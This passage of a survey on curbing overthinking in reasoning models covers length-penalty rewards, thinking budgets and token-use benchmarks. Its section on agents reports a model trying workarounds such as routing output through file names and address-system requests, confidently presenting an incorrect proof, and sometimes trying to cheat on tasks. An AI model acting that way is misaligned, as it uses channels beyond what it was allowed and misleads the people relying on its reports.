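Training the model to imitate its shortest correct responses reduced the average length on MATH500 only from 2,408 tokens to 2,360. Preference training, which makes a good response more probable relative to a bad response to the same problem, worked better. The good response was the shortest correct one, and the bad response was the longest. Of the three preference methods that Chen and colleagues tried, SimPO saved the most tokens. Its loss has the same form as the one SteadyThought uses to discourage premature switching.

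Even the shortest responses still contained 2.5 solutions on average, so the researchers also edited them. One version kept only the text up to the first correct answer. Another added the next solution that reached the right answer, which left the model an example of checking once. A third kept extra solutions only if they used a new strategy. These are the results on MATH500, all with SimPO:

| Good examples | Accuracy | Solutions per response | Tokens |
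|---|---|---|---|
| None (original QwQ) | 93.0% | 3.2 | 2,408 |
| Shortest correct response | 92.4% | 2.5 | 1,872 |
| First correct solution plus one check | 92.8% | 1.9 | 1,331 |
| Solutions with new strategies | 91.8% | 1.7 | 1,286 |
| First correct solution only | 91.0% | 1.4 | 1,016 |

When the model kept one check, it used 45% fewer tokens and solved one fewer problem out of 500. Removing that check saved another 315 tokens, but the model solved nine fewer problems still. The difference is small and comes from a single test, but it suggests that one check was worth the extra tokens.

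Chen and colleagues then ran the version with one check on four other tests:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 96.9% | 96.8% | 742 | 382 |
| GSM8K | 94.8% | 96.0% | 773 | 417 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.6% | 59.1% | 3,228 | 2,086 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 43.3% | 9,481 | 5,155 |

The paper concludes that the method maintains performance on hard problems. The drop on AIME 2024 is only one problem in 30, which doesn't contradict that conclusion, but a test that small could easily miss a real loss.

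Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, had less success with this kind of training. They used the shortest and longest correct responses of two small models distilled from R1. Imitation and DPO, another preference method, both appeared to do worse than cutting off the original model's responses at a fixed length. Chen and colleagues had used DPO to raise QwQ's accuracy on MATH500 to 94.0% with 1,930 tokens. But QwQ is a much larger model, and Chen and colleagues didn't compare their results with a simple cutoff, so it isn't clear how far the two studies disagree.

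### Rewarding shorter answers

Preference training uses a fixed collection of responses. A length penalty instead becomes part of the reward in reinforcement learning, so it keeps acting on whatever the model writes as training goes on. Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, described an early version for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For each answer *i* in a group of answers to the same problem, they calculate

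λᵢ = 0.5 − (lenᵢ − min_len) / (max_len − min_len)

Here lenᵢ is the answer's length, and min_len and max_len are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A right answer gets a length reward of λᵢ. A wrong answer gets the smaller of λᵢ and 0, so it can be penalized for being long but gets no bonus for being short. Training multiplies this length reward by a weight and adds it to the ordinary reward for correctness.

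Correct answers of 200, 600 and 1,000 tokens get length rewards of +0.5, 0 and −0.5. Because the scale is relative, correct answers of 990, 995 and 1,000 tokens would get the same three rewards, even though the differences in length hardly matter.

A reward that favors shorter correct answers, unlike one based only on correctness, can teach a model even from questions it always gets right, such as 2+3, because a 39-token answer scores higher than a 901-token one.

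Arora and Zanette use a gentler formula. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right one earns

1 − α · σ( (len − mean) / std )

The mean and standard deviation come from the correct answers to the same problem, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The constant α, which is less than 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user set the length. They add an instruction such as "Think for 600 tokens" to the prompt and train the model to comply. Their first model, L1-Exact, earns

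(1 if right, otherwise 0) − α · |requested length − actual length|

with α = 0.0003. They then train it further to make L1-Max, which treats the request as an upper limit. A right answer from L1-Max earns α · (requested length − actual length) + 0.5, kept between 0 and 1, and a wrong one earns nothing.

The table compares the formulas, assuming L1-Max uses the same α as L1-Exact. The Kimi row gives only the length reward, before weighting, while the other rows give the whole reward.

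| Method | Right, 200 tokens | Right, 600 tokens | Right, 1,000 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |
| L1-Exact, 600 requested | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 | −0.12 |
| L1-Max, limit of 600 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 |

L1-Exact is the only one of these methods that penalizes a correct answer for being too short. If a prompt requests 600 tokens for 2+3, a correct answer earns more reward the closer it is to 600 tokens.

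### What the length penalties saved and cost

Arora and Zanette trained their models on 3,200 mathematics problems for only 100 steps, which took about 20 hours on four or eight GPUs. At α = 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH500 fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by one point. At α = 0.2, its responses on AIME 2024 fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by two points. When asked for 1+1, the original model wrote more than a page, while a trained version answered within a few tokens.

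The penalty accounts for only part of this. Responses to the MATH500 and AIME problems also got shorter when α was 0, so the reinforcement learning itself shortened them. Compared with that training, α = 0.2 reduced token use by 22% on AIME 2024 and 77% on GSM8K, so the penalty had the most effect where the models had wasted the most tokens.

Arora and Zanette prove that, in an idealized setting, the model that maximizes their reward is still right every time. The proof relies on any right answer earning more than any wrong one, but it also assumes that the model can learn to answer every problem correctly. A real model may have to choose between a long attempt and a short, riskier one. Suppose it is right 90% of the time after 1,000 tokens and 80% of the time after 200. At α = 0.2, the average reward is 0.90 × 0.845 = 0.761 for the long attempt and 0.80 × 0.955 = 0.764 for the short one,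 so training slightly favors the less accurate choice. At α = 0.4, the short attempt would earn more on average even if it were right only 69% of the time.

Arora and Zanette's models did lose more accuracy at α = 0.4, but they explain the loss differently, saying that responses shortened too quickly for the model to adapt. Both effects could have contributed.

They also found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards can make even a mild penalty harsh. Suppose that every answer to a problem is right and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The average is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest answer has an advantage of

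(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

This division cancels out α, so a tiny length penalty affects training as much as a large one. Being the shortest of many right answers then counts as much as being one of only four right answers out of sixteen. When Arora and Zanette trained a model with this division, length and accuracy both fell sharply, so they left it out.

Kimi Team found that a length penalty could slow learning early in training, so they first trained without it and added it later. They also made a short-answer model by applying the penalty and a lower maximum length in a final round of reinforcement learning. It solved 60.8% of the AIME 2024 problems with an average of 3,272 tokens, while the full-length model solved 77.5%. On the easier MATH500, the best short model scored 94.6%, against 96.2% for the full-length one. As in the other results, accuracy fell little on moderate problems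 and much more on hard ones, though the short and long models differ in more than the penalty.

### Asking for a set length

Aggarwal and Welleck started with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which other researchers had made by further training the smallest model distilled from R1. In their own training, Aggarwal and Welleck asked the model for responses of between 100 and 4,000 tokens.

On mathematics, L1-Exact's average answer length was within about 3% of the requested length. Individual answers were less precise. Answers that were too long and too short cancel out in the average but not in the root-mean-square error, which was 18%. On other subjects, the average was off by 20% to 40%.

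With 512 or 1,024 tokens, L1's accuracy was 20 to 25 points higher than that of budget forcing, the method from *s1* that blocks or forces the end of a trace. Budget forcing often cut the model off in the middle of its reasoning, whereas L1 had learned to finish in the space available. L1-Max also beat GPT-4o on average over four sets of mathematics problems, by 47.8% to 45.6%, with about 800 tokens each. L1 had trained only on mathematics, so this doesn't show that it is a better model in general, but it does show that a small reasoning model can use a short trace well.

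To measure how length control affected accuracy, Aggarwal and Welleck gave the original model, DeepScaleR, extra training with a 4,000-token limit but no requested lengths. L1-Exact scored about one point lower than this retrained model, mostly because of AIME problems, and L1-Max matched it. This comparison isolates the effect of length control, but it doesn't measure any accuracy lost on hard problems by lowering the limit from the 24,000 tokens allowed in DeepScaleR's original training.

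### Repairing the loss

GRPO's loss unintentionally encourages long answers because it penalizes long wrong answers less per token. Repairing the loss only removes that incentive, whereas the methods so far actively encourage brevity. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* replaces each answer's length in the formula with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. This appears to have little downside. The paper reports no loss in reasoning performance, and its 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs.

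*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, makes a similar repair. It adds up the loss over all the tokens in a group of answers and divides by their total number. *UloRL* (2025) writes out the objective. Without the safeguards that keep each step small, it is

(1 / Σᵢ |oᵢ|) Σᵢ Σₜ ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ

with the same symbols as in the GRPO formula. Suppose a group contains one answer of 100 tokens and one of 900. GRPO gives each token of the short answer nine times the weight of a token in the long one, so the two answers have equal influence overall. DAPO gives every token a weight of 1/1,000, so the long answer has 90% of the influence.

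The DAPO team changed GRPO's loss because they observed that very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words. They argued that GRPO's averaging penalized such text too weakly, which let answer length and randomness grow in an unhealthy way. Both grew more steadily with the new loss, but the team did not report how often the trained model repeated itself.

Fixing the loss doesn't by itself make a model concise. GRPO's division by length favors short right answers as well as long wrong ones, so removing it also removes a small incentive to be brief. Nohara and colleagues' model, trained with a loss much like DAPO's, still wrote over 12,000 tokens per AIME problem. *UloRL* uses the token-level loss to train models to write ultra-long outputs, although it doesn't list DAPO's length penalty among the parts it adopts.

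DAPO also changes the penalty for long answers. Developers have to limit answer length during training, and they often treat an answer that hits the limit as wrong. This can punish sound reasoning just for being unfinished. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) explains that DAPO instead reduces the reward gradually as an answer goes beyond a set length.

*ReSPO* (2026) gives a simple version of the calculation. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the program subtracts

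max(0, (length − 4,096) / 4,096)

A right answer earns the full reward up to 4,096 tokens, 0.5 at 6,144 and 0 at the limit of 8,192. A wrong answer at the limit earns −2. Even the longest right answer earns more than a short wrong one. DAPO's own settings allow longer answers, with no penalty below 16,384 tokens and a limit of 20,480.

The DAPO team added their changes one at a time to the training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The graded penalty raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38% to 41%, and the token-level loss then raised it to 42%. These gains may depend on the order in which the changes were added, but neither change seems to have lowered accuracy.

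DAPO restrains very long answers, but it could do little to shorten answers to easy questions such as 2+3. Its length penalty begins far above the 901 tokens that QwQ wrote for that question, and its training skips any question that the model answers correctly every time.

### Cleaner examples and a single language

Starting R1's training with tidied reasoning traces substantially lowered its accuracy at first. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports that an early version trained on them solved 59.0% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributed the drop to the small number of traces. Later training raised R1's accuracy above R1-Zero's.

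Kimi Team also began with a small set of verified traces, chosen to show planning, evaluation, reflection and exploration. Both teams deliberately included examples of reflection, and neither aimed mainly for brevity. The starting examples could therefore make traces easier to read while preserving the model's habit of checking its work.

Well-chosen examples may also do little to help a small model. Before R1's distilled models came out, Arora and Zanette trained Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. After training, the models wrote much longer traces with more advanced-looking reasoning, but did worse on MATH and AIME 2024 than before.

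To reduce language mixing, DeepSeek added a second reward during reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

DeepSeek tested a reward for language consistency on the 7-billion-parameter distilled model. The reward was the share of words in a trace that were in the question's language, so a trace with 900 English words and 100 Chinese ones would earn 0.9 for an English question. The language stayed consistent with the reward, but without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward left accuracy about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in programming. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people found the results easier to read.

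This is one of the few cases in which developers used a reward to reduce a particular fault and measured that fault directly. The reward worked partly because a program can count English words. Recognizing a pointless check or a circular argument is much harder.

### Letting the model think more or less

A length penalty shortens a model's output on average. Another solution is to give the model more than one mode. The Qwen3 technical report (2025) describes how Qwen combined a reasoning model and an ordinary chat model in one. After training the model to reason, Qwen trained it on a mix of responses with and without a reasoning trace. A tag in the prompt indicated which kind to write, and examples tagged for no reasoning contained an empty trace.

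Users could also set a thinking budget. When the trace reached the limit, the program stopped it and inserted an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far. Qwen had not trained the model specifically for this, but reports that the model could continue from an unfinished trace once it had learned both modes.

Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model scored 83.8% on AIME 2024 with reasoning on before the last two stages of training, which added a non-reasoning mode and then general skills, and 81.4% after them. Qwen suspected that the wider range of tasks caused the drop. In July 2025 it went back to training separate reasoning and chat models, saying that this would give the best quality.

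A switch also has to be in the right position. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues tested the largest Qwen3 model on date arithmetic at five levels of difficulty, with reasoning off and on:

| Level | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Words, off | Words, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 | 261 |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.6% | 114 | 680 |
| 3 | 32.2% | 52.5% | 309 | 2,486 |
| 4 | 14.6% | 47.8% | 335 | 2,844 |
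| 5 | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 | 3,336 |

Turning reasoning off at level 2 would cut most of the words and lower accuracy by about two points, but at level 5 it would lower accuracy by 37 points. The questions look alike because they all ask for a date some time before or after another one, so a user can't be expected to know which ones the model can answer without reasoning.

On GSM8K, the researchers estimate that 80% of the extra words produced no measurable gain. A model that adjusted its own reasoning to what each question needs could leave out those words and average about 300 per problem, instead of 1,022 with reasoning always on.

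The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Korean company Naver trained a model to adjust the length of its reasoning to a budget chosen by the user. Naver used the rewards from L1, with larger budgets. It added "Think for maximum N tokens" to each training problem, with N set to 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384. The model trained for about 300 steps with the L1-Exact reward, to learn to control its length, and then for about 100 steps with the L1-Max reward, which encouraged it to stop before reaching the budget where possible.

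Commercial developers have also released models that vary how much they reason. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models (August 2025) to work at low, medium or high effort, depending on a word in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has an adaptive mode, in which the model decides when and how long to reason. A separate effort setting makes it reason more or less readily. Anthropic's announcement explains how to use these settings but not how it trained the model to decide.

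### Fewer checks and terser traces

Shorter traces contain fewer checks. Aggarwal and Welleck compared L1's responses at 512 and 4,096 tokens and found that words for self-correction and verification were about half as frequent in the short ones. Since the short responses were also an eighth as long, they would have contained about a sixteenth as many such words.

Most checks in early reasoning models found no errors, so removing them often does no harm. But a length penalty doesn't distinguish the useful checks from the rest. It rewards the model for skipping a check whenever the answer is right without it, and the model is trained to keep checking only by problems it would otherwise have gotten wrong. Few easy problems are like this, so a model trained mostly on easy problems could lose a habit of checking that it needs on hard ones.

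Terse traces may also be harder to follow. A length penalty applies equally to tokens that help solve the problem and tokens that only explain a step to a reader. There is some sign of this in L1's written solutions, which come after the trace and, at short lengths, were often only the final answer. Chen and colleagues, Aggarwal and Welleck, and Arora and Zanette did not test whether people could still follow the shortened traces, so it isn't clear how serious this problem was.

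### Did any of this reduce loops or contradictions?

The closest evidence on loops is Chen and colleagues' measure of process efficiency, the share of tokens in solutions that use new strategies. Training QwQ with one check raised it from 71.2% to 89.5% on MATH500. The model therefore repeated fewer complete solutions, but we can't tell from this whether it was less likely to get stuck before finding one.

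Whether a length penalty applies to wrong answers could make a large difference to such loops, because a trace that loops until it hits the limit has no right answer. Arora and Zanette's reward and L1-Max's both give it 0, the same as any other wrong answer, so they can discourage loops only indirectly, by making traces shorter in general. The penalties in *Kimi k1.5*, L1-Exact and *DAPO* also apply to wrong answers, so a loop scores worse than a short failure. In L1-Exact, a 4,000-token loop in response to a request for 600 tokens would receive a reward of −1.02.

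None of these papers reports how often its models looped before and after training, so it is unknown whether training reduced looping in practice. Kimi Team came closest to treating loops as a separate problem. Their training program detected repeated text, stopped the response early and could apply an extra penalty, but they didn't publish the effect on the finished model. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce looping either, since Phi-4 looped on AIME problems about as often after it as before.

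There is even less evidence about whether these methods reduce contradictions. None of these rewards compares the trace with the final answer. If a model works out 24 in its trace but gives 48 as its answer, an outcome reward checks only the 48, and a length penalty only counts the tokens. Shorter traces have fewer steps that could contradict each other, but they also give the model fewer chances to correct a contradiction.

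## How far have the failures declined, and where do they persist?

On easy questions, some newer models use less than an eighth as many tokens as a small model distilled from R1, but others use more than that model. The difference seems to depend more on the developer than on the release date. Models from 2026 still sometimes reach a right answer and then abandon it, and a model working as an agent can retry a failed action hundreds of times.

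### Easy questions

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on 1,460 easy questions, such as how many centimeters long a one-meter rod is. Llama-4-Maverick, a conventional model from Meta, wrote most of the questions, and the researchers kept a question only if the same model then gave the expected answer in all eight attempts. They also tested the models on hard puzzles and competition mathematics.

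| Model | Released | Thinking tokens, easy questions | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled into Llama, 8B | January 2025 | 1,307 | 93.2% | 19.8% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 235 | 97.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 1,588 | 98.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 706 | 99.3% | 58.3% |
| Updated R1 distilled into Qwen3, 8B | May 2025 | 1,926 | 96.6% | 35.7% |
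| Magistral Small | June 2025 | 3,303 | 95.7% | 42.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 154 | 97.1% | 57.9% |

The three 8-billion-parameter models are the fairest comparison across time, and the newer two generated more text than the oldest. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b generated by far the least and was still among the best on hard problems, so a model doesn't have to overthink easy questions to do well on hard ones.

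Even the models that generally used fewer tokens wrote too much on some easy questions. The smaller gpt-oss-20b wrote ten times as much on easy mathematics as on easy questions about other subjects. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question also lengthened traces by about 42 tokens.

In August 2025, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared traces from gpt-oss-120b and R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1. On the question of which continent Brazil is on, R1-0528's trace gave South America, double-checked it, and raised the possibility that the question was for a school assignment and that the answer could mention the southern hemisphere. The trace from gpt-oss-120b restated the question and gave the answer. On an AIME problem about apple trees, R1-0528 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. The gpt-oss-120b trace used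 clipped phrases and far fewer checks, though it still confirmed the total.

*Learning to Reason* (2025) found a smaller difference on a much larger set of problems. On 242,000 mathematics problems that an updated R1 and gpt-oss-120b both solved, R1 averaged about 15,500 tokens, 4.4 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Since both models solved all of these problems, the shorter responses weren't just failures, but the comparison leaves out any problems that gpt-oss-120b got wrong by stopping too soon.

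Not all of the difference is progress since R1. Nous Research found that OpenAI's models had used unusually few tokens on mathematics since o1. It also found that companies that keep their models private had generally reduced token use from one version to the next, while DeepSeek and Qwen had increased it.

### Tokens after the best stopping point

A short trace can still contain a lot of waste, and a long one may need every step. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured waste within each trace. They cut traces into steps of roughly 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. If *k\** is the earliest cut with the highest accuracy and *n* is the end of the trace, then

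overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k\*) / L(n)

accuracy lost = P(k\*) − P(n)

L is the number of thinking tokens up to that point, and P is the share of the 16 answers that were right. The table gives averages over mathematics, science and programming tests and shows the AIME loss separately.

| Model | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy lost, all tests | Accuracy lost, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 66.7% | 13.4 points | 9.8 points |
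| R1 distilled into Qwen, 14B | 64.8% | 9.5 points | 7.5 points |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | 68.6% | 8.9 points | 5.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 70.5% | 9.1 points | 2.5 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 74.4% | 5.6 points | 1.5 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 41.1% | 7.7 points | 3.0 points |

The two Qwen3 models, released in July and August 2025, wasted a slightly larger share of their tokens than the models distilled from R1. On MATH500, about 90% of their thinking came after the best stopping point. But they lost less accuracy on AIME problems, so their extra reasoning seems to have done less harm there. Only gpt-oss-20b had a much lower overthinking ratio.

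The measured accuracy losses are probably too high for all six models, because the method picks the best of many noisy measurements. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right at each of 30 cuts, so that continuing does no harm. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut would reach about 75% by chance, and the model would appear to lose 25 points. This bias disappears when a model is always right, so part of the newer models' advantage on AIME problems may come from their higher accuracy.

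### Token use in 2026

There don't seem to be published results for 2026 models on either of these tests. The available comparisons mostly count tokens on harder tasks, where a long response may be justified.

DeepSeek's models first became wordier. Artificial Analysis (2025), which tests AI models independently, reported that R1-0528 used 99 million tokens on its tests, compared with 71 million for the original R1. The two models have the same architecture, so the increase came from further training. According to SemiAnalysis, which cites DeepSeek's model card, the average for an AIME problem rose from about 12,000 tokens to 23,000.

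By 2026, DeepSeek let users choose how much its models reason. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, cites DeepSeek's figures for V4.1-Flash. The model averaged 4,600 tokens per answer on the 2026 AIME at an effort setting of 25, and 11,400 at 100. The higher setting raised its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, so a good deal of the extra text was useful. Even at 100, it wrote slightly less per AIME problem than the original R1, although R1 was tested on different problems.

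Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 27,000 output tokens per task at maximum effort, while Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 to get the same overall score. On programming tasks, Astra used a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 62 to Sol's 55. But Astra did worse than Sol on a set of tasks drawn from 44 occupations, where it took 24 turns per task to Sol's 45. Astra may sometimes have stopped too early, though fewer turns alone can't establish that.

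These figures can't show which change in training made a model more efficient, because developers also changed the base models, their size and the training data. Accuracy per token alone also can't distinguish between faulty logic, running out of space and wordiness, as *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

Rare loops can also be hard to notice in averages. Artificial Analysis divides a model's total output tokens by the number of tasks, which may mask a few endless responses among thousands of normal ones. Users have reported loops in gpt-oss-120b, despite its short average traces, and in GPT-5.4 mini. These reports illustrate that loops still happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people seldom post about responses that ended normally.

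Outsiders can't read the full reasoning traces of most commercial models, so they can't check how the tokens were used. Nous Research compared how many characters users could see with how many tokens they paid for. Open models showed about three characters per token, which is normal for English text. OpenAI's models and most Claude models showed about 0.3, because users received only a summary of the reasoning. If a model solved 2+3 thirteen times, the summary might mention it once. Only the developers can directly count failures in the hidden text, as Anthropic did when it found that answer thrashing had become rarer.

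### Right answers lost at high effort

More reasoning can still lower a score. Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, had a lower pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, at the maximum effort setting than at the one below it, according to its system card. Anthropic had told users at release that the model would "spend more tokens to get better results" at higher settings. Claude Mythos 5 had a similar drop on another programming test.

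These drops don't prove that the model found right answers and then abandoned them. Each setting involves separate attempts, so chance could explain a small difference, and a longer attempt is more likely to run out of time or space. Researchers have to follow individual traces to find abandoned answers.

A July 2026 experiment tested Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, on 1,198 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The model was prompted for its current answer at several points in each trace. In 14.9% of cases, it gave the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. The rate was 12.2% on MMLU-Pro and 28.8% on the harder GPQA Diamond.

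Lucky guesses could account for many of these cases. If a model guessed afresh among four options at nine points in a trace, it would hit the right answer at least once 92% of the time. A model that knew nothing would therefore often appear to have found the answer and lost it. The study tried to address this problem by running the affected questions again. The model lost the right answer again on 46.8% of them, far more often than on comparison questions. In about a quarter, it had given the right answer a probability above 90% before losing it.

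The second result makes pure guessing a less likely explanation, but the model may still have repeatedly lost answers only because these questions were hard. The experiment also covered just one model. Probes trained to stop the model before it lost an answer raised accuracy on the affected questions by at most 5.2%.

*Thinking Past the Answer* provides some evidence against guessing as the main cause. It tested five small models that reason about images. They lost a right answer in 6.6% to 14.2% of cases on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with pictures, and in 3.9% to 7.8% on AI2D, which asks about diagrams. The average rate was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 24% on questions where the model had to write its own answer. If most losses came from lucky guesses, the multiple-choice rate should be higher, because a guess is more likely to be right on those questions. Differences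 in difficulty between the two kinds of question may explain some of the gap.

Shorter traces don't necessarily prevent the loss of right answers. In the same paper, methods that ended reasoning early cut redundant text by up to half but did not reduce these losses. Stopping early helps only if the model stops while its answer is right.

### Agents that keep trying

A model working as an agent uses tools, so it can repeat actions as well as sentences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model needed a command-line tool to answer a simple question, but the tool returned no output. The model made 847 attempts and tried increasingly unusual workarounds, such as writing the output into file names and sending it through requests to the internet's address system. One of its code comments was "This is getting desperate". It then wrote and rewrote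 an apology for being unable to answer.

In another case, the model had to prove an inequality that can't be proved. It soon noted that the problem left out necessary information, but attempted a proof anyway. It wrote that it was giving up, continued, and then settled on a trivial version in which the free variables were zero. It went through that version 56 times before confidently presenting an incorrect proof.

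The second case closely resembles R1's behavior on questions with missing information, where doubt appeared early in the trace but seldom led the model to stop. Nous Research saw something similar in its 2025 tests, where an impossible puzzle produced the longest traces of all the logic puzzles because models tried many solutions before giving up.

An impossible task can lead a model to repeat itself because it never reaches the success that would normally end its work, and one failed attempt doesn't prove that the next will fail. The silent tool made this worse because it returned no error message, so the model couldn't easily tell whether the command was wrong or the tool was broken.

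Repeated failure should still make a solver less confident that a workaround exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one exists, and that if it does, each attempt has a 5% chance of finding it. After 100 failures, the chance that one exists is only about 0.6%. But if training gives the same zero reward for admitting failure as for failing, even a 0.6% chance favors another attempt. A penalty for extra attempts, or a reward for correctly reporting that the task is impossible, would give the model a reason to stop. Anthropic doesn't describe the rewards for these tasks, so this is only a possible explanation.

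Anthropic found that internal features related to desperation became more active as failures accumulated, often alongside repetitive reasoning. In some cases this happened before the model tried to cheat on the task. Anthropic sometimes used such signals during training to find and fix badly framed tasks. The system card doesn't report how often long runs of failed attempts occur, and the two cases above were chosen for their striking patterns.

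### Prompts that cause too much checking

Developers who build products on language models often add instructions such as "double-check your answer", which can cause overthinking in a model that already checks its work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to remove instructions to verify work, including requests to have a second copy of the model do it. According to Anthropic, these instructions make Opus 5 check too much, and removing them saves tokens "with no loss in quality". Anthropic also says the model comments on its own corrections more than earlier models did, and suggests telling it to mention only those that matter to the user.

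Anthropic gives no figures for the tokens saved. Its article *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its programming tool, for models such as Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its programming tests. This is consistent with the advice, but the cuts weren't limited to instructions about checking.

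Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much adding one sentence to the prompt can change the length of a trace. With Qwen3 models, asking for step-by-step reasoning increased thinking on easy questions from 1,493 tokens to 1,638 and slightly lowered accuracy. Telling the models not to overthink reduced thinking to 1,147 tokens without changing accuracy on those questions, but accuracy on hard problems fell from 43.1% to 42.0%.
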